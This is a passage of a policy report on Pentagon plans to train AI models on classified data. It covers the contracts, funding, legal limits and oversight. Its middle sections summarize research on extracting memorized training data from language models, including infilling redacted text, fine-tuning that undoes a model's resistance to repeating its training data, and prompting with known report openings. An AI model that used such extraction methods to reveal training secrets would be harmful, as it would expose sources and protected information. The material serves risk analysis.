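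## Training models on classified data

On 17 March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train versions of their models on classified data. Until then, the companies' language models on classified networks had used such data only as input. There is still no public confirmation that any of these models has been trained on it. The Pentagon has requested money for suitable data centers and private companies have announced others, but those facilities can also be used to run models without training them.

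### The proposal

An unnamed US defense official said engineers would copy a company's model into a data center accredited for classified work and train it there, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarizes the original article. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with security clearances. Officials wanted to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to test how well the models performed.

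The Decoder calls this the first known sign that makers of large language models might train them directly on classified data. Earlier contracts covered older computer-vision models and commercially available data.

Owning the data does not settle who owns the trained copy of the model, which would combine the company's weights with what the model had learned from government files. The company has an interest in weights that were expensive to produce, but it could hardly take them back to its offices if they contained secrets. The limit on company staff seeing the data may also be hard to keep, because engineers usually look at the training examples when a model learns something wrong. Unless the department finds its own specialists for that work, exceptions to the limit will no longer be rare.

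### What has happened since March

The most detailed evidence on the contracts comes from The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on more than 400 pages the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes. The Pentagon may give the companies "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases", and it hoped the exchange would allow "iterative refinement" of their models for intelligence analysis and other fields.

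A benchmark is a set of test questions with known answers. Running one does not change a model's weights, but a company that sees where its model fails can train it on similar material. "Refinement" could mean such training, or only improvements to the instructions and software around the model. The government redacted its descriptions of work later added to the contracts, so the documents neither confirm nor rule out training.

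An amendment of 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military units. OpenAI says they will have clearances and cleared safety researchers will also be involved. The training proposal would need people like these, but the amendment describes them as helping the government install and use the system.

In September Vincent reported on "military-tuned" models, which could suggest the training had begun. She does not say what the companies tuned them on, and she also calls the models on GenAI.mil, an unclassified site, "government-tuned". Breaking Defense (2026) had already described that site's models as modified versions of the public ones. OpenAI called its own "a custom version of ChatGPT" with built-in safety controls. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT Mil keeps its data within its own environment and does not use it for training. The tuning therefore probably consisted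 of changes to security, settings and behavior.

A company can also tune a model's behavior without any classified data. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". Engineers could produce such a model by training it on invented examples of military questions that it should answer. OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the document was a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

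### Data centers and money

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that a shortage of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips had made it harder for the CIA, the NSA and other agencies to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified clouds. Training a model takes more memory and computing power than running it, so the agencies could not have trained those versions on the same networks.

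Cloud companies are adding capacity for classified work. Amazon launched a cloud service for companies' Secret-level work in June (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). A month later, the cloud company CoreWeave and the defense contractor Leidos announced an AI cloud for intelligence and defense agencies. Constantin (2026) reports in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that it will run in data centers accredited as Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), the secure sites where agencies handle their most closely held intelligence.

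The government's own plans are much larger. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) requests $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of SCIF-accredited data centers and the supercomputers to fill them. The summary of the request does not mention training on classified data. The entire sum is in the mandatory part of the budget, and the ordinary budget line for developing the AI Arsenal's strategy shows zero. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* explains that the mandatory money depends on Congress passing a separate reconciliation bill.

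President Trump gave agencies more direct permission in June. The White House's NSPM-11 lets them use "commercially or internally customized" AI where security or the mission rules out a standard commercial product. Customizing a model often includes fine-tuning it, so NSPM-11 supports the proposal in principle, although its public text does not mention classified training data. Trump also asked for a plan for high-security AI computing by 3 September. An agency could therefore claim authority to train a model on classified data today but might lack the computers to do it.

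### Why training weakens access control

Suppose an agency has two reports on a foreign shipyard. One describes satellite photographs and is open to every analyst who covers that country's navy. The other comes from an informant inside the yard, and only a small group may read it. A retrieval system would leave the informant's report out of the answers it gives most analysts.

Now suppose engineers train a model on both reports. An analyst without access to the informant's report asks when the next submarine will launch, and the model answers that faulty pumps have delayed it until May. Only the informant knew about the pumps. The answer has no label, and the weights contain no record linking it to a particular report. The analyst may repeat it in a briefing without realizing that it could expose the informant. The agency could block all questions about the shipyard, but then analysts would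 also lose what the model learned from the photographs.

Correcting a mistake is also harder. If the agency discovers that the informant invented the story, engineers can try to remove the report's influence from the trained model, but it is difficult to prove that none remains. The safest remedy is to take a copy of the model saved before the training and train it again without the report.

### What researchers have recovered from models

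Researchers call it memorization when a model's weights hold specific content from its training data, and extraction when someone gets that content out. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) uses a common test that splits each training text into an opening and a continuation, gives the model the opening, and checks whether the output contains information from the continuation of any text in the collection. Counting matches with any text suits classified data because revealing one report in response to the opening of another is still a leak.

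A match does not prove memorization, because a model can sometimes guess the text. Military reports use stock phrases, so a model that has seen none of the reports may still complete "the weather was" correctly. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore argues for running the same test on comparable texts that were not in the training data. For a classified model, the agency would need to set aside some reports before training, then compare the results for those reports with the results for the ones used in training.

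The same 2025 study of fine-tuned models gives a stricter definition, called counterfactual memorization. In its usual form, the score for a report *x* is

mem(*x*) = (average performance on *x* of models trained with it) − (average performance on *x* of models trained without it).

A stock phrase scores near zero because models can complete it whether or not they trained on the report containing it. The informant's remark about the pumps would score high if only models trained on that report could produce it. Measuring this directly is expensive because it requires training many models.

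The size of the problem depends heavily on the training method. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) tested LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. It found models trained this way "highly resistant" to extraction, even with a looser definition of memorization. This is the most favorable finding for the Pentagon's proposal in this research. But the attacker in the study gives the model only a signal to start writing, and an insider who already knows the first half of a report has a much better starting point.

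Diffusion language models allow other attacks because they can fill in missing words anywhere in a text, whereas most chatbots write from beginning to end. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tests whether such models can be made to reveal their training texts by filling in gaps. The models were fine-tuned in three ways: by adjusting all the weights, with LoRA, and on pairs of questions and answers. For the third method, the paper also examines whether someone who knew an answer could recover the private question behind it. Governments often release documents with the sensitive words blacked out, and an attacker could try to have a military model trained on the originals fill them in. An analyst's question can be sensitive too, because it shows what the agency is worried about.

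A model can also pass a leak test and leak later, because further fine-tuning can undo a chatbot's tendency not to repeat its training data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes experiments in which a researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from the model's earlier training, not from the new data. If one office trained a model on secrets and another later fine-tuned it to write better memos, the second office could unintentionally make the model reveal those secrets.

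### A worked example

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini and colleagues gave models the openings of passages from the models' training data and counted how often they reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly (a token is a word or part of a word). They found that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, had memorized at least 1% of its training data, a large collection of mostly public text.

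Suppose engineers train a model on 10,000 classified reports of 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) each. Each report divides into ten passages, each with a 50-token opening and a 50-token continuation, for a total of 100,000 passages. At a rate of 1%, the model would reproduce 1,000 of them. If these were spread at random, the chance that a given report had at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The other two rates in this table are assumptions, included to show how much the results depend on the rate.

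| Share of passages memorized | Passages the model can reproduce | Reports with at least one such passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | About 100 |
| 1% (GPT-J's minimum) | 1,000 | About 960 |
| 10% | 10,000 | About 6,500 |

The rate for a Pentagon model could be lower or higher than 1%. GPT-J learned its text in its original training, and LoRA fine-tuning might produce a much lower rate. But *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), summarizing Carlini's work, reports that memorization increases with the model's size, the number of times a text appears in the training data and the length of the opening the attacker supplies. Today's leading models are far larger than GPT-J. Intelligence agencies also quote one another's reports, so the same passage may appear dozens of times.

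Many of the recovered passages would be harmless, because the text that appears most often is likely to be standard headings and warnings. But counting exact matches also misses leaks. The exact words of an article matter in a copyright case, whereas any wording would expose the fact that an informant works at a shipyard.

### Classifying the weights

The simplest protection is to classify a model at the level of the most secret data it was trained on, much as a summary carries the markings of its sources. Even if only one report in a million is Top Secret, the cautious choice is to treat the whole model as Top Secret.

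Classifying a model at the highest level of its training data keeps it away from people without the right clearance, but has serious drawbacks. A unit that works on the Secret network could not use a model trained on any Top Secret data, even if 99% of the data were Secret or below. The agency would also have to protect every copy and backup at the Top Secret level. A single label does not enforce need to know, so everyone on the Top Secret network could question the model about an informant described in a report that very few of them may read.

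Because a compilation of unclassified items can be classified, even the trial on unclassified data could produce a classified model. Commercial satellite images are a fairly safe choice, but a model trained on years of maintenance records might reveal a fleet's readiness, information that officials might well classify. They would have to test what the model can reveal to decide whether to classify it, since each record would be unclassified on its own.

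### A model for each compartment

To preserve need-to-know restrictions, an agency could train a separate model on each compartment's data and limit its use to people with access to that compartment. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the cost of this approach because engineers can keep one original model and store the changes from training on each compartment's data in a small separate file, which they load only for authorized users.

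Questions that draw on several compartments are harder to handle. To give someone with access to two compartments an answer that combines both, engineers would have to train another file on the two sets of data or find a reliable way to merge the existing files. Ten compartments have 1,023 possible combinations (2¹⁰ − 1). An agency would need only the combinations its staff use, but it would have to update the relevant files whenever someone withdrew or corrected a report.

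Separate models also conflict with the administration's goals for AI. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to share customized technology across the national security agencies "to support multiple missions where possible". Hegseth ordered the data opened partly so that people could combine information they had kept apart, and an agency gains less from pooling the data when it separates its models more strictly.

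### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can influence the result of a computation. Take two collections of reports, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one contains an extra report. A training process *M* satisfies the limit if, for every set *S* of possible trained models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Pr means probability, ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for cases where the limit fails. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, adding the report can make any outcome at most about 1.11 times as likely. An attacker who studies the model then learns almost nothing about whether the report was in the training data or what it contained. Engineers achieve this by capping each example's effect on the weights during training and adding random noise.

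The guarantee covers single records, but secrets often appear in several. If eight reports mention the same informant, the factor for removing all eight is e^(8ε). With ε at 1, that is nearly 3,000, compared with 2.7 for one report, so the guarantee is very weak. Engineers could group all the reports on one informant and protect them as a unit, but they would first have to find every report, including those that do not name the informant.

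The noise also makes the model less accurate. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained from the start with differential privacy. Google's tests detected no memorization, but the company judged such models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Fine-tuning an existing model this way should reduce accuracy less, because the model keeps what it learned from public data.

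Differential privacy poses a deeper problem for intelligence work because it lets a model learn patterns that many reports share, but not details that only one contains. That is fine for recognizing tanks in thousands of images, but the most valuable fact in an intelligence database may come from one source on one occasion, and a model trained with strong privacy protection would be unlikely to learn it.

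### Filtering and testing

Engineers can also remove the most dangerous material before training, for example by deleting informants' names, leaving out entire compartments and keeping only one copy of each repeated passage. Removing duplicates is easy and helps because models are more likely to memorize repeated text. Hiding identities is harder, because a description such as "a pump engineer at the northern yard" may identify someone as well as a name does. Another filter can check the model's answers for secrets before users see them, but it has to recognize each secret in any wording, and any list of secrets it uses is itself sensitive.

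Someone also has to test whether these protections work. The 2025 contracts have the companies forecast the risks of their own models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessment would serve the public better. She was discussing risk forecasts in general, but the objection applies especially to leak tests, because a company that hopes to sell a trained model has little reason to search hard for secrets in it, and outsiders could not check a classified result.

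The government could do the testing itself. NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon (through the NSA director) and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard AI testing methods by 3 October. It also lists data "spillage" among the incidents agencies must be able to handle. A sensible method would include attackers who already know part of a report, as an insider might.

### Is the training worth it?

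Officials argue that training on classified data should make models more accurate on military tasks. Commercial models learn mostly from public text and images, which contain little about how a particular missile launcher looks under camouflage or what a unit's abbreviations mean. The argument is reasonable, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a comparison of the same model before and after training on military data. Its planned trial on unclassified data suggests that officials were not yet sure training would improve accuracy.

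The case for training on classified data is strongest for images, sound and radar signals. Thousands of labeled pictures can teach a model to recognize a launcher, but a written description supplied by software will not help it much. Training may also help where troops have no reliable connection to a data center. Washington Technology's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026) describes companies that fine-tune open models for classified settings. One person it interviewed argued that a model "85% as capable" is better than a leading one that troops cannot reach. The 85% figure is illustrative rather than measured, but the argument applies to a ship or a forward base that has lost its connection. An agency's own staff could also fine-tune an open model, so no AI company would need to see the data.

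Retrieval is usually better than training for answering questions about written reports, because it can give the model the relevant passage with its date, source and markings, and the analyst can check the answer against the original. Nicolas Chaillan, whose platform Ask Sage serves thousands of Defense Department teams, told Fortune (2026) that ways to use commercial models on confidential data without exposing it were "probably a $2 billion market".

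Retrieval also fits Hegseth's 30-day target for deploying new models. If engineers had trained Anthropic's model on Maven's records, they would have had to repeat the work on its replacement. For each new release, the department would have to either wait for the training or use the model without it.

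## Laws and rules that still limit the use of the data

Hegseth's January memo could change the Pentagon's own rules, but not acts of Congress or the President's orders. Those still govern which data a model may access or be trained on, and who may use the model. They mostly favor sharing ordinary military records with people who need them, but are much stricter about nuclear, allied and medical information.

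### The limits in the memo

Under the memo, the CDAO can direct a release only to "cleared users" with a "valid purpose", and only "consistent with security guidelines". The Barrier Removal Board can waive only "non-statutory requirements".

The memo's phrase "cleared users" makes sense for classified data, but much of the department's data is unclassified, and many people who work with it have no clearance. Read literally, the memo lets the CDAO order the release of truck repair records to an analyst with a Secret clearance but not to an uncleared mechanic who fixes the trucks. Hegseth probably meant anyone approved to use that kind of data.

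"Valid purpose" is a looser test than need to know, which it appears to replace. Executive Order 13526 defines need to know as a finding that a person "requires access to specific classified information" for a lawful government function. An engineer who wants five years of submarine tracks to see whether a model finds anything useful in them has a valid purpose, but would have a harder time showing a need for those particular tracks. Hegseth wanted more experiments of this kind, so the two tests could often lead to different decisions.

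The memo does not identify its "security guidelines", but the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) issued some in March. In *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026), the office's director, Michael Thomas, wrote that agencies must follow all existing rules on classified and controlled unclassified information when they use AI. The notice prohibits staff from entering either kind into a system that is "Internet-enabled", connected to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or "otherwise connected" to an unaccredited environment. The word "otherwise" suggests that Thomas meant only unaccredited systems, and only that reading fits the Pentagon's current practice. A strict reading of the first two conditions, though, could rule out many commercial clouds, even accredited ones.

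Thomas distinguished "open" AI systems, which may learn from what users enter, from "closed" ones, which change only when their developers change them. A third type takes in outside information but keeps users' information inside. He set no separate rules for each type and did not decide whether agencies may train models on classified data. A system on an accredited network could comply with the notice's rule on connections and still learn from one analyst's Secret report and repeat it to another analyst who has no need to know it.

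### The main legal limits

Executive Order 13526 supports Hegseth's aims more than his complaints about barriers suggest. It directs agencies to make classified information available "to the maximum extent possible" to people who qualify for it, and to use common technical standards that make access easier. It also treats the Defense Department as a single agency under the rules for passing information along, so the Army can share its own Secret maintenance data with the Navy without outside consent, provided the recipients need it.

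The Director of National Intelligence sets additional rules for intelligence about sources and methods. An agency can also mark information "originator controlled" (ORCON), which lets it supervise where the information goes under the director's policy guidance on the marking, *ICPG 710.1*.

| Limit | Source | What it forbids | Who can change or waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need to know | Executive Order 13526 | Giving people classified information that their work does not require | The President; agencies only in a few narrow cases |
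| Originator control | Executive Order 13526 and ODNI's guidance | Passing on marked information without the originating agency's approval | The originating agency, for its own information; the President |
| Special access programs | Executive Order 13526 and Title 10 | Opening a program to more than a fairly small, approved group | The President for the general rule; program officials approve individuals |
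| Restricted Data | Atomic Energy Act | Giving people nuclear weapons information that their duties do not require | Only Congress can change it; the Energy Department authorizes access |
| Intelligence shared by allies | Executive Order 13526 and agreements with allies | Protecting information less strictly than the ally requires | The ally, for its own information |
| Health records | Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and its privacy rule | Disclosing identifiable patient records without consent or a legal exception | The patient, for their own records; the health department, which writes the rule; Congress |
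| Contractors' technical data | Title 10, defense procurement rules and the contract | Giving other companies designs that a contractor developed at its own expense, with few exceptions | The contractor; Congress for future contracts |

Whether the Pentagon can share the copies of CIA reports on its networks depends largely on whether they are marked for originator control. If a report carries the marking, the Pentagon needs the CIA's approval before passing it to new readers, despite the January memo's reference to "any DoW data". Without the marking, the Pentagon can share it with people who have a clearance and a need to know, subject to the director's rules on sources and methods. Search software can comply with the marking by showing a report only to approved readers. Training a model on marked reports is harder to reconcile with the marking, because the CIA would have to approve every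 future user of the model, including people it could not yet identify.

Restricted Data is the most firmly protected category in the table. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material. The U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data* allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to show defense personnel only what was "required in the performance of his duties". The head of the person's agency must certify the need, and there must also be a finding on the person's security. The Energy Department has since taken over the commission's role in weapons. Congress wrote this need-to-know rule, so neither Michael's board nor the President can waive it.

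Allies can also set conditions on how the US uses the information they share. For example, Australia might provide recordings of a foreign submarine on the condition that only certain US Navy analysts use them. The executive order would require the Navy to protect the recordings at least as well as Australia demands. If the Navy used them to train a model for the whole fleet, Australia could object that thousands of people were now benefiting from its source. It could also stop sending recordings, a risk no US official can waive. The Navy might not notice the problem if its software had merged the recordings with American data and removed the label showing their origin.

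Special access programs are designed to prevent wide access. The executive order permits them only if the number of people who ordinarily have access is "reasonably small". A model that serves only one program's staff can stay within that limit, but one trained on data from several programs and open to all their staff would probably exceed it.

The HIPAA privacy rule applies to military hospitals and the department's health plan, but an exception for the armed forces lets hospitals tell commanders what they need to know about a service member's health for a military mission, without the patient's consent. A list of soldiers who are unfit to deploy easily fits the exception. Ten years of brain scans for a general medical model would be much harder to justify, although engineers could use the scans once the hospital had removed everything that identifies the patient. The evacuation data that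 Stanley's team connected during the Iran campaign may have fallen under the exception, but Stanley did not give the legal basis.

The Pentagon's rights to contractors' data depend mainly on who paid for the development. If a company designed an engine with its own money, the Pentagon can usually use the drawings internally but cannot show them to another company without permission, except in narrow cases. Searching them with a model on a government-only network is probably internal use. But if the AI company's engineers can read the drawings while they fix the model, the Pentagon may have disclosed one contractor's designs to another. If the government paid for all the development, it can normally share the drawings as it likes.

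### Can a Pentagon board waive a presidential order?

The need-to-know rule comes from an executive order, which is not a statute because the President issues it without a vote in Congress. On a literal reading of the memo, the Barrier Removal Board could waive the rule for a large AI project as a "non-statutory requirement".

Hegseth almost certainly cannot waive the need-to-know rule in Executive Order 13526 or authorize others to waive it. He can delegate only powers that he has, and he has no general power to suspend an order from the President. The order allows only narrow exceptions. The agency that originated the information can waive need to know for historical researchers, former presidents and vice presidents, and certain former senior officials. In an emergency, an agency head can disclose classified information to someone who is not normally eligible, to meet an imminent threat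 to life or defend the homeland. The agency must keep such disclosures to a minimum and report them promptly to the originator. Neither exception covers routine software development, and there would be little reason to define them so carefully if any department could waive the rule at will.

Congress has also backed the President's rules on access with a statute. Section 3161 in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2014) required the President to set procedures for access to classified information that are "binding upon all departments, agencies, and offices of the executive branch". If the Pentagon waived those procedures, it would conflict with both that law and the President's order.

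Under Section 3161, Congress made the President's procedures binding as a whole, including whatever the President added to the minimum contents listed in the statute. President Clinton added need to know in Executive Order 12968 of 1995, which carries out the statute. The board's lawyers could reasonably argue that Congress never protected need to know, because the statute lists only other requirements, such as background investigations, access to employees' financial records and a chance to respond for people who lose access. The statute lets an agency head depart from the procedures for national security reasons, but only to deny or end a person's access.

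President Trump could change the rule by amending the executive orders. NSPM-11, which he signed five months after Hegseth's memo, did not amend them. It tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers" to AI, but also requires their AI to follow applicable laws, policies and guidance.

The board can waive only the department's own procedures, but these still cause much of the delay in releasing data. It could shorten a security review, accept another service's approval of a piece of software, or drop a signature that only a Pentagon manual requires. Some of the department's procedures, however, carry out higher rules. The Information Security Oversight Office has to approve an agency's regulations for carrying out Executive Order 13526, so waiving part of one could leave the Pentagon in breach of the order. Hegseth also told the CDAO to bring all the department's AI policy into line with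 his memo, so officials can rewrite some rules permanently instead of waiving them case by case.

The law's requirements are clearer than how they would be enforced. The office can inspect an agency's handling of secrets, but it reports violations to the agency's own leadership, which in this case means Hegseth or an official he has designated. Ordinary staff are at greater risk of punishment. The executive order provides for sanctions, up to dismissal, against anyone who negligently discloses classified information to an unauthorized person. A waiver that the board had no power to grant might not protect an official who relied on it.

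### NSPM-11 and the missing rules

NSPM-11 divides the administration's policy on AI for the military and intelligence agencies into four pillars. Adoption means finding uses for AI and removing unnecessary obstacles. Adaptation means starting with commercial or open-source products from a range of suppliers. Assurance means agencies must test AI and make sure it is reliable and controllable. They must also make sure no company can disable or alter a system the military depends on without the government's approval. Accountability makes commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use, including respect for Americans' privacy.

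Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, along with its associated guidance. An important question for the data order is what will replace those rules. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) describes Biden's framework as prohibiting some uses of AI, identifying high-impact uses that needed closer scrutiny and setting minimum practices for managing risk. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, the administration repealed the old memorandum because it burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors.

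Trump directed the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for military, intelligence and classified networks, to issue a new policy for governing AI in national security systems by 3 September 2026. The policy should follow the rules for civilian agencies as closely as is appropriate. A classified annex and an update to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, were due by the same date. Neither the new AI policy nor a revised directive appears to have been made public by early December.

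It is unclear whether officials finished the baseline AI security practices, which were due on 3 October. The practices may be finished but unpublished, because the budget director and three senior White House officials in charge of science, security or cyber policy must review them before publication. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* deals with the committee's structure and requires national security systems to meet cybersecurity standards at least as strong as those for other federal systems. The memorandum provides useful general protection for the data but does not replace a policy on AI.

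EPIC, a privacy group, argues that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and gives agencies little guidance on protecting them. EPIC published this four days after Trump signed the memorandum, before the new policy was due, so the lack of a framework could have been a matter of timing. The objection is stronger now, three months after the deadline, because agencies no longer have to follow Biden's minimum practices and outsiders cannot tell what has replaced them.

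*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written by two former officials for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a more favorable reading. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the memorandum requires safeguards as well as speed. But he warns that its standards depend on the government's ability to check them, which will take independent evaluation, standard tests, skilled people and computing power. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, especially in keeping people responsible for what AI does. His main doubt is whether anyone will trust this White House to carry out the memorandum.

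Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, goes further and treats the memorandum as a turn toward caution, citing its testing requirements and its ban on unlawful surveillance. He compares it with Trump's earlier AI orders, while EPIC compares it with Biden's framework. Both can be right, because the memorandum contains more safeguards than Trump's earlier orders but fewer specific ones than Biden's framework.

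Nguyen also notes that the memorandum doesn't settle whether the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful. In practice, the executive branch decides this for most of the limits on classified data. NSPM-11 expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. In its alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the four pillars to become contract requirements. If so, the government could enforce them against its suppliers.

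### An AI system to manage classification

Some barriers to sharing exist because officials classify too much. If an officer marks a routine repair report Secret, no one can upload it to GenAI.mil, uncleared mechanics cannot read it, and an allied air force that flies the same plane may have to wait for a review. Even if the CDAO requests the report, the marking stays in force until someone with the right authority changes it.

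On 5 October 2026 Feinberg ordered a pilot of software meant to help manage sensitive information. In his memo he blamed outdated procedures for "trapping vital data in stovepipes", according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). Within six months, the Pentagon will start with a small deployment of the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools. In August the Air Force had asked companies for ideas to replace the manual process. In its notice, it described hundreds of officials working with old programs and outdated documents, high error rates, and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages.

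If the pilot succeeds, Feinberg also plans to make ACME the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions. An original decision is the first finding that a piece of information needs protection, for example that the range of a new radar is Secret. People who later mention the range in a report only have to apply that decision.

An "authoritative reference" could be a searchable record of what officials have decided. That would raise few legal problems, and it would be useful because many errors come from guides that are out of date or hard to find. The phrase could also mean that the software makes the decisions. Executive Order 13526 does not allow for that, because it defines an original classification authority as "an individual authorized in writing". The Pentagon would have to keep a person in charge of each decision or ask the President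 to change the definition. A person who approved thousands of ACME's suggestions a day might satisfy the order's wording while exercising very little judgment.

Josh Wallin, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that Feinberg is right about over-classification and that automation could reduce it. Wallin thinks most information is probably not so sensitive that a wrong marking would matter much. But he worries that software could misclassify sensitive information faster than people do, and that someone might share it before anyone noticed. An adversary could then obtain it from an ally with weaker cybersecurity. Adversaries can also piece together a secret from many declassified fragments, and faster declassification would give them more fragments. Wallin also questioned how short the pilot is.

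Even a low error rate would matter at this scale. If ACME processed the whole paper backlog and marked one page in a thousand too low, it would mismark 140,000 pages. That rate is only an illustration, and human reviewers might well do worse. Most of the mismarked pages would probably be harmless, as Wallin suggests, but the Pentagon would not know which ones to worry about.

To judge the pilot fairly, officials need to know how often people get the same decisions wrong. A 2010 law required evaluations that could help. Inspectors general had to review their agencies' classification practices twice and look for causes of persistent errors. The second evaluation was due by September 2016, so any baseline from these reviews is now about a decade old. The Pentagon did not immediately tell Lawrence which AI models the pilot would use.

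### Oversight by Congress and auditors

Congress set rules for AI security in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, three weeks before Hegseth wrote his memo. Courtney contrasts the act's binding requirements with the speed that Hegseth demands. Section 1512 requires the department to adopt a common security policy for its AI systems, including protection against data leaks and tampering with models. Section 1513 calls for security standards for the AI it buys from companies. It is unclear how much progress the department has made on either.

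Congress ordered the security policy, so the Barrier Removal Board cannot exempt the department from having one. But the board could probably waive individual rules within the policy that come from the department rather than the act.

Congress may never learn about such waivers, though it has drafted a notification rule for autonomous weapons. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would add a section to Title 10 on notifying lawmakers when officials waive the Pentagon's directive on those weapons. A similar rule for the Barrier Removal Board would let lawmakers see which data protections the board had removed, without requiring the department to publish that information.

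Individual members of Congress have focused on other parts of the AI program. A week after NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would protect troops and allies if a new weapons directive shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force (Gallego (2026)). In March, Senator Jim Banks asked for a staff briefing on the AI steering committee that Congress had ordered the Pentagon to create. The Institute for Law & AI argues that steady interest from even one or two members can keep such a body from being neglected. Such interest could probably do the same for the data order, but no member is publicly known to have taken it up in this way.

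The defense act for fiscal year 2027 was still before Congress in early December, so it is too soon to say what it will require about data. Nguyen wants Congress to write NSPM-11's main safeguards into this year's defense and intelligence legislation, including its accountability rules and money for independent evaluation. The Barrier Removal Board or a future president acting alone could not override safeguards set by statute.

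A new executive order may make it harder for Congress to get information from contractors. On 20 November Trump told all federal contractors to notify the White House and the relevant agency "immediately" when Congress asks about their work for the executive branch, according to Crowell & Moring. They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider covered by executive privilege, the President's claimed right to keep some internal discussions confidential. This could affect oversight of the opened data because companies such as Palantir and Accenture run much of the software that holds it and could be important witnesses if something went wrong.

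The Pentagon's inspector general is better placed to examine the data itself, as the audit of Advana showed, but the law lets the Secretary of Defense stop an audit that requires access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence matters if stopping it is necessary for national security. The inspector general must then inform Congress. This power covers the kinds of data that the public knows least about, though Hegseth is not known to have used it against an audit of AI.

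The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can review the program from outside the department, but it does not appear to have published a review of the data order. GAO has a legal right to agencies' records, though intelligence agencies have often resisted its inquiries. It can only recommend changes. A useful review would start by checking a sample of disputed requests to see whether the people who received the data needed to know it and whether the board had waived any requirements.

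### Less public information about the office in charge

After the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, it removed the names of senior officials from its website. Vincent found that the site also no longer gives basic details of the office's priorities and structure. The Pentagon declined to provide an up-to-date outline of the office's organization. An anonymous source told her that Colonel Molly Solsbury, whom the department had named director of Maven only in August, had left the post and that several other senior jobs were unfilled.

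Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI company, told Vincent that reorganizing is normal but that who runs Maven "isn't a minor detail". The office could have good security reasons for withholding some names, but they are less convincing for an organization chart, since the Pentagon released one for the same office in 2025. Members of Congress can still ask for the information privately.

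## Information about Americans in military and intelligence data

The data Hegseth opened includes a great deal about Americans, many of whom have never worked for the government. Most of the rules on searching it predate language models, and they are much looser for information that agencies buy than for messages they intercept.

### How the information gets in

Much of the information about Americans in military and intelligence data exists because the Pentagon is a very large employer. It keeps its staff's evaluations, pay records and home addresses, and its health plan covers more than nine million people, including spouses, children and retirees. Applicants for security clearances also list relatives, former spouses, people who know them well and foreign contacts, so a person can be in a government file because a cousin applied for a job at the NSA.

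Intelligence agencies also collect Americans' messages when they target foreigners, which they call incidental collection. If the NSA reads the email of an arms dealer in Dubai, it also gets the replies from an American shipping company. Much of this happens under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets agencies obtain foreigners' communications from US companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies collect from hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). The NSA stores the messages in large databases and gives other agencies access to some of them. In a post in Techdirt's *Section 702*, a privacy advocate objects that the FBI can search for and read the American side of a conversation without a warrant.

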